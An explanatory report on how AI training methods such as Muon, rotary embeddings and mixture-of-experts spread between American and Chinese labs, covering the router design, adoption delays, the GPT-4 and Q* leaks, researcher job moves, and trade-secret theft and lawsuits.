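Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tested Muon in early 2025. In a matrix with A rows and B columns, Muon's typical change to a single weight shrinks as the larger of A and B grows. Moonshot multiplied each update by 0.2√max(A, B), which keeps the typical change at about 0.2 before the learning rate (the overall step size) applies, roughly matching AdamW. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used AI software library, a lab can then reuse the learning rate it tuned for AdamW, which saves it an expensive search for new settings. Mohak Chugh writes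 in the blog post *Muon* that Muon halves training cost overall.

PyTorch now includes Muon, and users can choose Jordan's original scaling or Moonshot's. The method thus went from the US to China, where a company with more computing power adapted it for large models, and came back in a tool anyone can download. Moonshot has since developed a further version called MuonClip. Su, the inventor of RoPE, had joined the company by then and helped spread the American idea by publicly explaining why Moonshot chose Muon. American labs that keep their training methods private may also use Muon, but reports of this are unconfirmed.

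### What made these methods easy to copy

All three methods are short. EleutherAI's PyTorch code for RoPE is fewer than 40 lines, and kaiokendev's fix is a single division. The methods also came with code, which gave readers much of the detail needed to make them work. Readers of a paper without code often have to work that out themselves. People could also test the methods with little compute, on a small model or one that somebody else had already trained.

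Tests that need little compute matter most for people without a reputation. Su's "about" page jokes about a lack of papers at the major AI conferences, but EleutherAI could run the code instead of relying on Su's credentials. A method that pays off only in very large training runs would be much harder to spread this way, because the people who post on forums cannot afford the runs needed to show that it works.

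These cases fit the RAND scheme, in which small, visible insights should spread fastest, but they cannot confirm it, since they are known only because they succeeded. EleutherAI remarked in 2021 that a tremendous number of papers claimed to improve the transformer and that very few of the improvements worked well across different code. Methods shared in blog and forum posts, which nobody reviews, probably fare no better. RoPE's lag of three months therefore shows only how quickly one successful method spread, and the many methods that no other lab picked up have no lag to measure.

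Some good ideas also go unnoticed. Models can break down when the oldest tokens of a long text are discarded to save memory, and two papers in 2023 found almost the same fix, which is to keep the first few tokens. According to Su's blog, an outsider had published this finding several months earlier on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. If the researchers had not seen that post, a correct and useful method was public for months while other people worked it out again. To measure how well forums spread ideas, a researcher would have to collect every method posted in a given month, including the failures, and check which ones later appeared in major models.

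## Mixture-of-experts: why an open idea took years to be adopted

Rotary position embedding went from a blog post to another group's large model in under three months. Mixture-of-experts took much longer to be widely adopted, although Google published it just as openly. Google researchers described the modern version in January 2017, five months before the transformer, and built very large models with it in 2020 and 2021. Labs in China and the United States had working versions of their own by the end of 2021. Yet most of the best-known language models up to 2023 were *dense*, meaning every token passes through the whole network. Mixture-of-experts became the usual design for large open-weight models only in 2024 and 2025.

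### How the router works

After attention, each transformer layer passes every token separately through a feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. If x is the token's vector, the layer works like this:

1. The router multiplies x by a matrix of learned numbers, which gives one score per expert.
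2. Softmax turns the scores into shares, as it does in attention.
3. The router keeps the k experts with the largest shares. In most models k is between one and eight.
4. Those experts process x. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its share and adds up the results.

As a formula, with the sum running over the k selected experts:

y = Σ pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

Here pᵢ(x) is the share of expert i and Eᵢ(x) is its output. If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, their shares are about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. If k is 2, only the first two experts run, and the layer's output is 0.64E₁(x) + 0.24E₂(x). Some models rescale the two shares so that they add up to 1. The next token may go to different experts, and each mixture-of-experts layer has its own router.

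The experts in a mixture-of-experts model usually don't divide neatly by subject, such as biology or law. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model from Mistral sent biology abstracts and philosophy papers to its experts in very similar proportions. The routing depended more on the form of the text. For example, indentation in code always went to the same experts.

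Routers have a tendency to overuse a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router favors it even more, and the others hardly learn anything. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, used this one:

penalty = α · N · Σ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert. The constant α, set to 0.01, controls how much balance matters. If four experts split the work evenly, every f and P is ¼ and the penalty is 0.01. If one expert gets every token and all the probability, the penalty is 0.04. Training cannot adjust f directly, because f counts yes-or-no choices, but it can adjust P, which changes smoothly with the router's weights.

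### What the design saves

Researchers measure a model's size by its number of weights, which they also call parameters. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion of them are active for any one token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Processing a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition:

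- DeepSeek-V3: 2 × 37 billion = 74 billion operations per token
- A dense model of the same size: 2 × 671 billion = 1,342 billion operations per token

A dense model with as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3 would need about 18 times as much computation. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as answering does, because it also involves calculating how to adjust the weights. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the dense model would have needed about 6 × 10²⁵.

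The compute-efficiency gain is less than 18-fold, though, because the dense model would probably be better. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, treat a dense model with the same total number of parameters as the upper limit of what a mixture-of-experts can achieve. The gain depends on how much computation a dense model of equal quality would need. Their 16-billion-parameter model matched DeepSeek's dense 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the same text, using about 40% of the computation, which is a gain of about 2.5-fold.

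The design saves computation but not memory. The next token might need any expert, so all 671 billion parameters have to be in memory. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, while a dense model with the same computation per token would take up 37 gigabytes.

### Google's four papers

The idea of dividing work among expert networks dates from 1991. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) made it practical for language by running only a few experts at a time, even when a model had thousands. This work used recurrent networks and came before the transformer, which Shazeer also helped invent. One of the models needed about 6% as much computation per word as the best published model and predicted news text slightly better after the same number of passes through the data. The largest had 137 billion parameters.

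Three years later, Google put experts into a transformer. In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) replaced every other feed-forward network with a mixture-of-experts layer and trained a 600-billion-parameter model to translate 100 languages into English. Training took four days on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. The team's best dense model, with 2.3 billion parameters, took six weeks on the same number of chips and translated less well. GShard also limited how many tokens each expert could accept at a time. If both experts chosen for a token were full, the token skipped the layer.

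In January 2021, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer introduced the Switch Transformer, which had a simpler router. They found that the router could send each token to just one expert. Shazeer's 2017 team had assumed that it needed to send each token to at least two, so that it could learn by comparing them. A small Switch Transformer matched the quality of a comparable dense model in a seventh of the training time, and the largest had 1.6 trillion parameters.

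These models were for translation or for fine-tuning on particular tasks. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a mixture-of-experts model that could be compared with GPT-3, a general model that handles new tasks from instructions or a few examples. GLaM had 1.2 trillion parameters but used only 97 billion for each token. It scored higher than GPT-3 on average across 29 tasks, with about half the computation per token and a third of the training energy. Newer chips and better software accounted for part of the energy saving, and Google had filtered its training text carefully, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the experts.

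### Working versions at other labs

GShard and the Switch Transformer relied on TPUs and Google's own software, while most other labs used Nvidia's GPUs and many preferred PyTorch. In March 2021, two months after the Switch Transformer paper, *FastMoE* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a free system for training mixture-of-experts models with PyTorch on many GPUs. The team came from Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and a start-up called Recurrent AI. With FastMoE, users of Megatron-LM, a popular program for training transformers, could convert a model to mixture-of-experts with two lines of code. BAAI used FastMoE for Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, which it announced that June.

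Alibaba passed a trillion parameters in May 2021. In *M6-T*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained a model on images and text with 480 GPUs, and noted that Google had used 2,048 TPU cores for its giant models. They also questioned one of Google's conclusions. When they removed the balancing penalty from a smaller model, some experts processed many more tokens than others, but the model wrote slightly better image captions. They then divided the experts into groups and sent each token to the best expert in each group, which was faster than picking several from a single list.

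Meta and Microsoft followed within a year of the Switch Transformer. Meta's researchers trained models of up to 1.1 trillion parameters and released the code and weights. Their paper, *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021), estimated that on a modest budget the design could match a dense model's performance with about a quarter of the computation. Microsoft's *DeepSpeed-MoE* (Rajbhandari, Li and colleagues, 2022) reported a fivefold saving. Microsoft's model had 52 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active, and matched a dense model with 6.7 billion.

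The method lag was therefore quite short. Alibaba had a working version 11 months after GShard and four months after the Switch Transformer. The lag from the 2017 paper was more than four years, but for most of that time there was no large transformer with experts to copy.

### Why the early giants changed little

The trillion-parameter totals that made headlines were a poor guide to how capable the models were. By Du and colleagues' count, both GShard and the largest Switch Transformer used only about 1.5 billion parameters for each token, less than 1% of their totals, while GPT-3 used all 175 billion of its parameters. The 1.6-trillion-parameter Switch model did worse on a reading-comprehension test than a Switch model a quarter of its size that did about ten times as much computation per token.

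They were also awkward to use. Stored at two bytes per parameter, Meta's largest model takes up 2.2 terabytes, so it needs 28 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The dense model that Meta trained with similar computation takes up 13 gigabytes and fits on one GPU. The larger model was better, but few outsiders could run it, so releasing its weights did much less to spread the design than releasing BERT's weights had done to spread the transformer.

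Google and Meta had both tried mixture-of-experts and published the results, but they chose dense designs for their main models. Google returned to one for PaLM in April 2022, and Meta used one for its LLaMA models, even though it had its own mixture-of-experts code.

### From Mixtral to Kimi K3

According to leaked descriptions, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was a mixture-of-experts, so the best closed models may have switched earlier than the public record shows. Among open-weight models, the turning point was Mixtral, which Mistral released in December 2023. It has eight experts in every layer and uses two for each token. Mistral called it "8x7B", which suggests 56 billion parameters, but the total is 47 billion because the experts share the rest of the network, and only 13 billion are active for each token.

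Mixtral matched or beat Llama 2 70B, Meta's best open-weight model, on almost all the tests Jiang and colleagues ran. On a test of competition mathematics it scored 28.4%, against 13.8% for Llama 2. It was also smaller in total than the dense model it beat, which was not true of any of the giant 2021 models. Some of that advantage must have come from Mistral's training data and other methods, since the two companies trained their models separately. Mistral also contributed code to vLLM, a free program for running language models, so that people could run Mixtral efficiently on ordinary GPUs. Within the month, *Aurora* (2023) described a version fine-tuned for Chinese. The original had answered mostly in English when greeted in Chinese.

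In January 2024, Dai and colleagues at DeepSeek argued that in models with only 8 or 16 experts, each expert has to learn too many unrelated things. They split the experts into smaller ones and used more of them per token, which keeps the computation the same but allows many more combinations. A router that picks 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. If each expert is cut into four, the router picks 8 of 64 and has more than 4.4 billion. DeepSeek also set aside some *shared experts* that process every token, so that the others don't all have to learn the same common knowledge. Dai and colleagues credit the prototype of shared experts to Rajbhandari and colleagues at Microsoft, who had introduced it for engineering reasons. DeepSeek's design therefore drew on work from two American companies, and it later became a model for others.

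DeepSeek-V2 applied the design at a larger scale in May 2024, and DeepSeek-V3 followed in December. V3 also balances the load among experts more gently. The router adds a small bias to each expert's score when it selects experts, but ignores the bias when it combines their outputs. After every training step, the program lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The older balancing penalty can make a model worse if it is too strong, so DeepSeek kept only a very weak one to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. The final training of V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

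In 2025 the design spread to most of the major open-weight model families. Some of the people behind these models had worked on mixture-of-experts for years. Zhilin Yang, who co-wrote FastMoE, had founded Moonshot AI, and An Yang and Junyang Lin, who co-wrote M6-T, worked on Alibaba's Qwen.

| Date | Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
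| June 2020 | GShard | Google (US) | 600 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.3% |
| January 2021 | Switch-C | Google (US) | 1.6 trillion | 1.5 billion | 0.1% |
| December 2021 | GLaM | Google (US) | 1.2 trillion | 97 billion | 8% |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral (France) | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek (China) | 236 billion | 21 billion | 9% |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek (China) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 6% |
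| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | Meta (US) | 400 billion | 17 billion | 4% |
| April 2025 | Qwen3, largest version | Alibaba (China) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9% |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI (China) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3% |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | 117 billion | 5 billion | 4% |

The models that were widely adopted use a much larger share of their parameters for each token than GShard or the largest Switch Transformer did, and most use a far larger number of parameters per token. They are also general models that people can talk to, while GShard could only translate.

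Open-weight models have kept growing. In July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. It is almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4, according to the blogger scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). A dense model as large as K3 would need about 76 times as much computation per token as DeepSeek-V3, so K3 is almost certainly a mixture-of-experts like K2.

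### Testing the explanations for the delay

Dependence on Google's hardware and software is the easiest explanation to check. It was an obstacle in early 2021. Jiaao He and colleagues wrote that March that the only system able to train such models at scale was tied to TPUs and closed to the public. But their own system, FastMoE, offered an alternative that same month, and Alibaba trained its very large model on GPUs soon afterward. Shazeer's 2017 experiments had also run on GPUs. Dependence on Google's tools may have delayed other labs by several months, but it cannot explain why the design was still uncommon in 2023, or why Google used a dense design for PaLM.

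Unstable training was a longer-lasting problem. A tiny change in a router's score can send a token to a different expert. Training failed when Fedus and colleagues used fast 16-bit arithmetic for the whole model. They fixed this by using 32-bit arithmetic inside the router, and also made the network's starting weights smaller. These measures worked for the 1.6-trillion-parameter model but not always for a smaller one that did more computation per token. For GLaM, Google skipped faulty updates and went back to an earlier saved copy of the model when training went wrong.

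Other labs had less trouble with instability. Artetxe and colleagues trained their models without Google's smaller starting weights, and DeepSeek reported no failure in V3's pretraining that forced it to return to an earlier checkpoint. Instability probably made a large run look risky in 2021, when a failed run could waste months of computing time, but it did not stop labs from finishing one.

Moving data between chips was a more persistent problem. A large model's experts sit on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to its experts and back at every mixture-of-experts layer. Shazeer and colleagues had warned that a cluster's computing power could be thousands of times greater than the capacity of the network between its chips. When He and colleagues tested FastMoE on two GPUs, performance was half that of a single GPU because the chips spent so much time exchanging data. DeepSeek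 eventually dealt with this by writing its own communication code and arranging V3's training so that the chips exchanged data while they calculated. Google had published the layer's short formula, but other labs took much longer to work out this kind of engineering.

The explanation best supported by the papers is that mixture-of-experts models need a lot of memory to run. Rajbhandari and colleagues wrote that the models' size and the difficulty of running them quickly "severely" limited their practical use. Their 52-billion-parameter model was cheap to train but had about eight times as many parameters as the dense model it matched. They knew of no system designed for running such models, so they built one.

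Mixture-of-experts models also lose their advantage when few people are using them. Suppose a model is generating one token for each of eight users. A dense model's chips read each weight from memory once and apply it to all eight tokens. In a model with 64 experts that uses two per token, the eight tokens may need 16 different experts, so the chips read the weights of all 16 and use each expert for only one token. With thousands of users, each expert has many tokens to process and the advantage returns. Du and colleagues noted that GLaM's extra parameters raised the cost of serving it, especially when traffic was low. Few language models had heavy traffic before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The boom that followed probably made mixture-of-experts more attractive, although none of these papers tests that.

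Doubt about the benefits also held labs back. Fedus and colleagues asked why so few people used mixture-of-experts models, and the first reason they gave was that making dense models bigger had worked so well. A lab that wanted its own GPT-3 could follow a proven recipe for a dense model. Two papers from December 2021 also reached different conclusions about how scale affects the advantage of mixture-of-experts over dense models. Artetxe and colleagues at Meta found that the advantage shrank as models grew and disappeared after fine-tuning. Du and colleagues at Google found that the two designs performed about equally at small sizes and that mixture-of-experts performed better at larger ones. The teams used different data and different numbers of experts, so a third lab could not easily tell which result would apply to its own model.

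It remains unclear how much of recent progress mixture-of-experts explains. Epoch AI's newsletter points out that DeepSeek-V3 does not look very different from GPT-2, apart from changes such as mixture-of-experts, and suggests that better data accounts for most of the efficiency gained between the two models. Still, a two- to fivefold saving is worth a lot to a company that spends millions of dollars on a training run.

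Of the explanations for the slow adoption, serving costs and doubt about whether the design worked fit the timing best, and Mixtral reduced both. It needed less memory than the dense model it beat, and anyone with a few GPUs could download it and test its performance. DeepSeek-V3 then showed that the design worked in a much larger model. Meta had trained mixture-of-experts models since 2021, but it first used the design for its Llama family in April 2025, four months after V3.

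## Rumors, leaks and people who change jobs

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published no description of the model's design. Within four months, a podcast guest and a newsletter had both described GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model, and an engineer at Meta had written that people in the industry were already sharing such information. Knowledge also spreads when employees take jobs elsewhere and, occasionally, when someone steals it.

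### What a rumor carries

Engineers at competing companies traded know-how long before there were AI labs. Eric von Hippel's *The Sources of Innovation* (1988) describes how engineers build informal networks, at conferences and elsewhere, and use them to share proprietary know-how with employees of rival companies. An engineer who never shares anything can't expect much help in return. In at least one industry, almost everyone was willing to share.

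A conversation can reveal that a method works, roughly what direction a lab took, and perhaps a number or two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND, in sorting their experts' comments, described insights as ideas that someone could share in a 30-minute call. They also noted how important it is to know what does not work, and gossip usually leaves that out. A lab may have tried a dozen versions of a method before one trained properly, and a competitor that hears only the method's name may have to repeat most of the failures.

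Even a general outline of a technology can help a rival develop it, as happened with the atomic bomb. In August 1945 the US government released the Smyth Report, a public account of how it had built the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the important secrets were the advanced technical ones. His critics thought the general outline would save the Soviet Union time. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites the historian Michael Gordin, who concluded that the critics were more right than Groves. Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve.

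But they also needed the details, and spies supplied about 10,000 pages of them. Getting the design of the plutonium bomb from two different spies reassured the Soviet leaders that it would work and was not American disinformation. An AI lab that hears a rumor from one person also can't be sure it is true, and planning a large training run around a false rumor would be expensive.

Some knowledge is hard to pass on in writing, even at length. Experienced researchers develop a sense of which problems are worth working on, and they often can't explain how they know. A competitor can get that judgment by hiring them.

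### The GPT-4 leak

The newsletter SemiAnalysis described GPT-4's design in general terms in January 2023, before OpenAI announced the model. The rumor became widely known on 20 June, when George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said on the AI podcast *Latent Space* that GPT-4 was an eight-way mixture with 220 billion parameters in each part. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4's Secret Has Been Revealed*, Mikhail Parakhin, who led Microsoft's work on Bing, had hinted at this the day before. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of PyTorch who worked at Meta, wrote on 20 June that he might have heard the same.

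Three weeks later, SemiAnalysis published a much more detailed account, Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023). Only paying subscribers could read most of it, but the details soon leaked onto Twitter, and The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarized them.

| | Hotz | SemiAnalysis | Other evidence |
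|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Mixture of eight models | Mixture-of-experts with 16 experts, two used at a time | Nvidia has used a "GPT MoE 1.8T" model as an example |
| Total parameters | 1.76 trillion (8 × 220 billion) | About 1.8 trillion | Nvidia's chief executive gave about 1.8 trillion |
| Size of each expert | 220 billion | About 111 billion | None |
| Training text | Not given | About 13 trillion tokens | Nvidia's chief executive said "several trillion" |
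| Training cost | Not given | About $63 million | OpenAI's chief executive said more than $100 million |

The two accounts agree on the general design and the total size but not on the number of experts. Hotz also said that the model did "16 inferences", without explaining what that meant. In the SemiAnalysis version there are 16 experts, and the two that run at a time have 222 billion parameters between them, so Hotz may have been repeating a garbled rumor, with the right numbers attached to the wrong things.

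Hotz described the method even less accurately, saying that OpenAI had trained the same model eight times and combined the results with a little trick. In published mixture-of-experts models, the experts train together as parts of one network, so a lab that followed this description literally would have built something else.

OpenAI has never confirmed any of this. The best later evidence comes from Nvidia, which sells OpenAI its chips. In March 2024 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said OpenAI's latest model had about 1.8 trillion parameters, according to the transcript in Ernest Chiang's *Think in Context*. Nvidia also used a 1.8-trillion-parameter "GPT MoE" model to illustrate how its chips perform. Nvidia might well know the true figure, but the number had already been online for months and Huang could have been repeating it. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models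 in 2025, it said they were mixtures-of-experts but did not say whether GPT-4 was one too.

Of SemiAnalysis's claims about GPT-4, the training cost fits the other evidence worst. At an event in April 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, and he said it had cost more than that. SemiAnalysis's estimate was lower, but both figures could be right if SemiAnalysis counted only the computing time for the final run and Altman included earlier experiments and salaries.

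Patel and Wong also concluded from GPT-4's speed that it used only some of its parameters at a time. To produce each token, a dense model's chips have to read every parameter from memory. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes. Keeping up with a fast reader takes about 33 tokens a second, so the chips would have to read about 67 terabytes a second. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can read about 27, yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at a comfortable reading speed on older chips and at a low price. The argument depends on the rumor that GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters, because a much smaller dense model could have been just as fast.

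The leak does not seem to have changed much at Meta. Chintala had heard the rumor by June 2023, and Meta had its own mixture-of-experts code, but in July 2024 the company released Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Its developers said they chose a dense design to keep training stable. Meta switched its Llama models to mixture-of-experts only after Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 showed in public that the design worked.

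Patel and Wong thought OpenAI was hiding the design because others could replicate it, and they expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and at least five other companies to match GPT-4 before long. Google, Anthropic and Meta all had comparable models by the summer of 2024. Meta's model was dense, so the company evidently did not need GPT-4's supposed design to catch up.

### Q* and Strawberry

In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back, Reuters reported that the company had a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). Some of the report's claims have held up better than others.

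The project was real. Altman called the report an "unfortunate leak" when The Verge asked about it a week later. Reuters also wrote that several researchers had sent the board a letter warning about a powerful discovery, and that this letter was one factor in Altman's dismissal. The Verge's source said the board had never received such a letter, and Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, later gave other reasons for the decision.

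Reuters' description of the technology was accurate but not very informative. Its source said that, given vast computing resources, the new model could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students. GPT-4 had already scored 92% on a standard test of grade-school word problems, so if Q* was important, it must have been because of how the model learned to solve the problems. Reuters had no information about that.

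Outsiders tried to work out what Q* was from its name. Q-learning is a kind of reinforcement learning, and A* is a search method for finding the shortest path, so many people guessed that OpenAI had combined a language model with a search through possible lines of reasoning.

A second Reuters report, in July 2024, was much more useful. Citing an internal OpenAI document, it said the project was now called Strawberry and aimed to have models plan ahead and carry out "deep research" on the internet. OpenAI was pursuing this with a special form of post-training, which one source compared to STaR, a method that Eric Zelikman and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, had published in 2022. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning for many problems, and developers then train it on the attempts that reached the right answer. Anyone who looked up the paper would have found a simple version of rewarding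 a model for correct final answers.

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, that September, and its researchers confirmed that it was Strawberry. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's long written reasoning, and it did not mention a search algorithm. Its deep research product followed in February 2025. The July report had therefore been right about the direction of OpenAI's work, while the popular guess based on the name "Q*" had probably been wrong. Neither report gave enough detail for another lab to reproduce the method.

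Buck Shlegeris (2026) writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that he had heard OpenAI kept quiet about this kind of training while wrongly assuming that the other companies already knew about it.

### How far ahead insiders are

Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, tried to quantify what AI company employees know that outsiders don't. Shlegeris guessed that a job at a frontier lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic would be about as useful a source of information as a crystal ball showing everything Shlegeris would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months, including rumors.

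The figure is one person's guess, though lab employees whom Shlegeris asked gave a similar one. It measures how useful the information is for making AI safe, so a secret worth a lot of money may count for little. Shlegeris is also unusually well informed for an outsider, talking all the time to researchers at frontier labs, who occasionally let slip what sounds like an important trade secret. The figure would be higher for someone who only reads published papers.

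Shlegeris bases the number on three kinds of knowledge. Employees' biggest advantage is knowing how their company trains models to be safe and how its managers react to problems. They also hear about new models early. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and Q* existed at least ten months before o1 came out. But competition now pushes labs to release models soon after finishing them, so this advantage has shrunk. Shlegeris considers knowledge of algorithms and architecture the least important of the three, though there have been exceptions. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic knew DeepMind's finding about model size and training text before DeepMind published it.

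Employees' knowledge is also limited, because they learn their own company's secrets but not its competitors', and labs keep some projects from most of their staff. Shlegeris nevertheless estimates that a technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and an outside researcher doesn't. Some labs are good at tracking rumors about each other, and Shlegeris often hears gossip about one company from friends at another.

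Economists have studied leaks in other industries. Edwin Mansfield's 1985 paper, the first systematic study of how fast industrial secrets reach competitors, used data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months, and they generally learned the details of how a new product or process worked within about a year. The two periods presumably start at different times, since a firm that has only just decided to begin has no details to leak.

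If SemiAnalysis's detailed account of GPT-4 is right, the model fits Mansfield's pattern fairly well. Pretraining ended around August 2022, and the account came out 11 months later. But a year's head start matters more in AI than it did in most industries in the 1980s. If better methods halve the computation needed every eight months, a lab using year-old methods needs about 2.8 times as much as an up-to-date rival. Mansfield's figures are also averages over many kinds of firm, and a firm can't directly observe what its competitors know.

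### Changing employers

A new employee can supply much of what is missing from a rumor, even without taking any files from their old lab. Someone who has spent two years training models at a frontier lab knows which approaches failed and can recognize a training run that is going wrong.

California makes it easy for researchers to move between labs. A state law from 1872 voids most non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to join a competitor for some time after they leave. California courts also won't block a move just because the new job would make it hard to avoid using a former employer's secrets. A researcher can therefore leave OpenAI on a Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. Trade-secret law still forbids passing on confidential methods, but skill and general experience belong to the employee, and it is hard to separate them from those methods.

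In Britain, employers can enforce reasonable non-compete clauses and can keep departing staff at home on full pay during long notice periods. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, used restrictions of up to a year for some staff there. In a year, much of what a researcher knows about current training runs goes out of date, though the researcher's skill remains. The restrictions probably give Google's secrets only limited protection, because many of its AI researchers work in California.

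People often move between the leading labs. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. A group of former OpenAI employees, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, started Anthropic in 2021. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer and the modern mixture-of-experts layer, left Google to found Character.AI. Google brought him back in 2024 in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. The next year Meta hired several people who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its new superintelligence lab.

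Showing that a particular method traveled with a particular person is much harder. William Fedus and Barret Zoph, who wrote Google's Switch Transformer paper with one colleague, had both joined OpenAI by the time it released ChatGPT in November 2022. That doesn't show that they brought mixture-of-experts to GPT-4, because GPT-4's pretraining had finished by about August of that year, and OpenAI's researchers could have read the paper when it came out in January 2021.

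Some researchers have moved from American labs to Chinese ones. Moonshot AI's founder, Zhilin Yang, studied at Carnegie Mellon University and co-wrote the language model XLNet before starting the company in Beijing. Yonghui Wu, a co-author of Google's GLaM paper, went to ByteDance in 2025 to lead research on its models. Shunyu Yao left OpenAI for Tencent the same year. Such moves may still be the exception. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace looked up 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were in 2025.

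DeepSeek relied heavily on researchers trained in China. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, traced the careers of about 200 people who had written DeepSeek's papers. They reported in 2025 that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. Nearly a quarter had some experience at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China. The returnees could have brought back a good deal of know-how, especially if they included senior people, but the study suggests that DeepSeek could have built its models without hiring from American labs. Its China-trained staff could learn about mixture-of-experts models from the papers Google and Microsoft had published.

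### Theft and lawsuits

The most serious criminal case so far involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Prosecutors said that in 2022 and 2023 Ding copied thousands of pages of confidential files while working with two technology companies in China, including one Ding had founded. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

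The stolen files described Google's AI chips and data-center systems, and the software that lets thousands of chips work on one training run. They were not instructions for building a language model. Such files could save a company years of engineering, but only if it could also build or buy the hardware. Prosecutors did not need to show that anyone in China had used the files, so the case provides little evidence of how much theft has helped Google's competitors.

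The disputes between American companies are about hiring. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. The next month it also sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had recruited xAI's staff to get xAI's source code and its methods for building data centers quickly. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint against OpenAI. She found that xAI had described what departing employees did but no misconduct by OpenAI itself, and allowed xAI to file a revised complaint.

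Lawsuits can discourage leaks even when they fail. Agarwal and colleagues found that when a semiconductor company had a reputation for suing, its former employees took less of its knowledge to their new employers, according to a summary by SSTI, an American organization that promotes technology-based economic development. The effect was stronger if the new employer was too small to afford a court case, but OpenAI, Google and Meta can all afford one.

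Court cases also give a skewed picture of how secrets get out, because copying files leaves evidence a company can show a judge, while explaining a training method from memory leaves almost none.

### Do the labs need to guard their secrets better?

RAND held a workshop in May 2025 to find out which leaks are easiest to bring about. Twenty experts, ten in person and ten separately, judged 44 ways of obtaining an insight without permission, for attackers ranging from a lone amateur with up to $1,000 to a major government with up to $1 billion. They were most worried about people. Staff can give away secrets in casual conversation or in a conference talk, and the experts thought even an amateur could exploit former employees or trick current ones.

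These ratings show what experts think is possible, not how often it happens. Only one of the 20 was an expert in AI research. Most of the others worked in security, which may have made them more alert to threats than to whether a stolen idea would be useful. They also disagreed about whether the strictest protections were worth the drawbacks. At RAND's highest security level, researchers could not work remotely, would face travel restrictions and might have to live on site.

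Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more alarming case in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that thousands of people had access to the labs' most important secrets, with hardly any background checks or internal barriers. He said researchers talked at parties in San Francisco, and a Chinese company could recruit any of them. Friends had told him that ByteDance emailed almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them a senior job.

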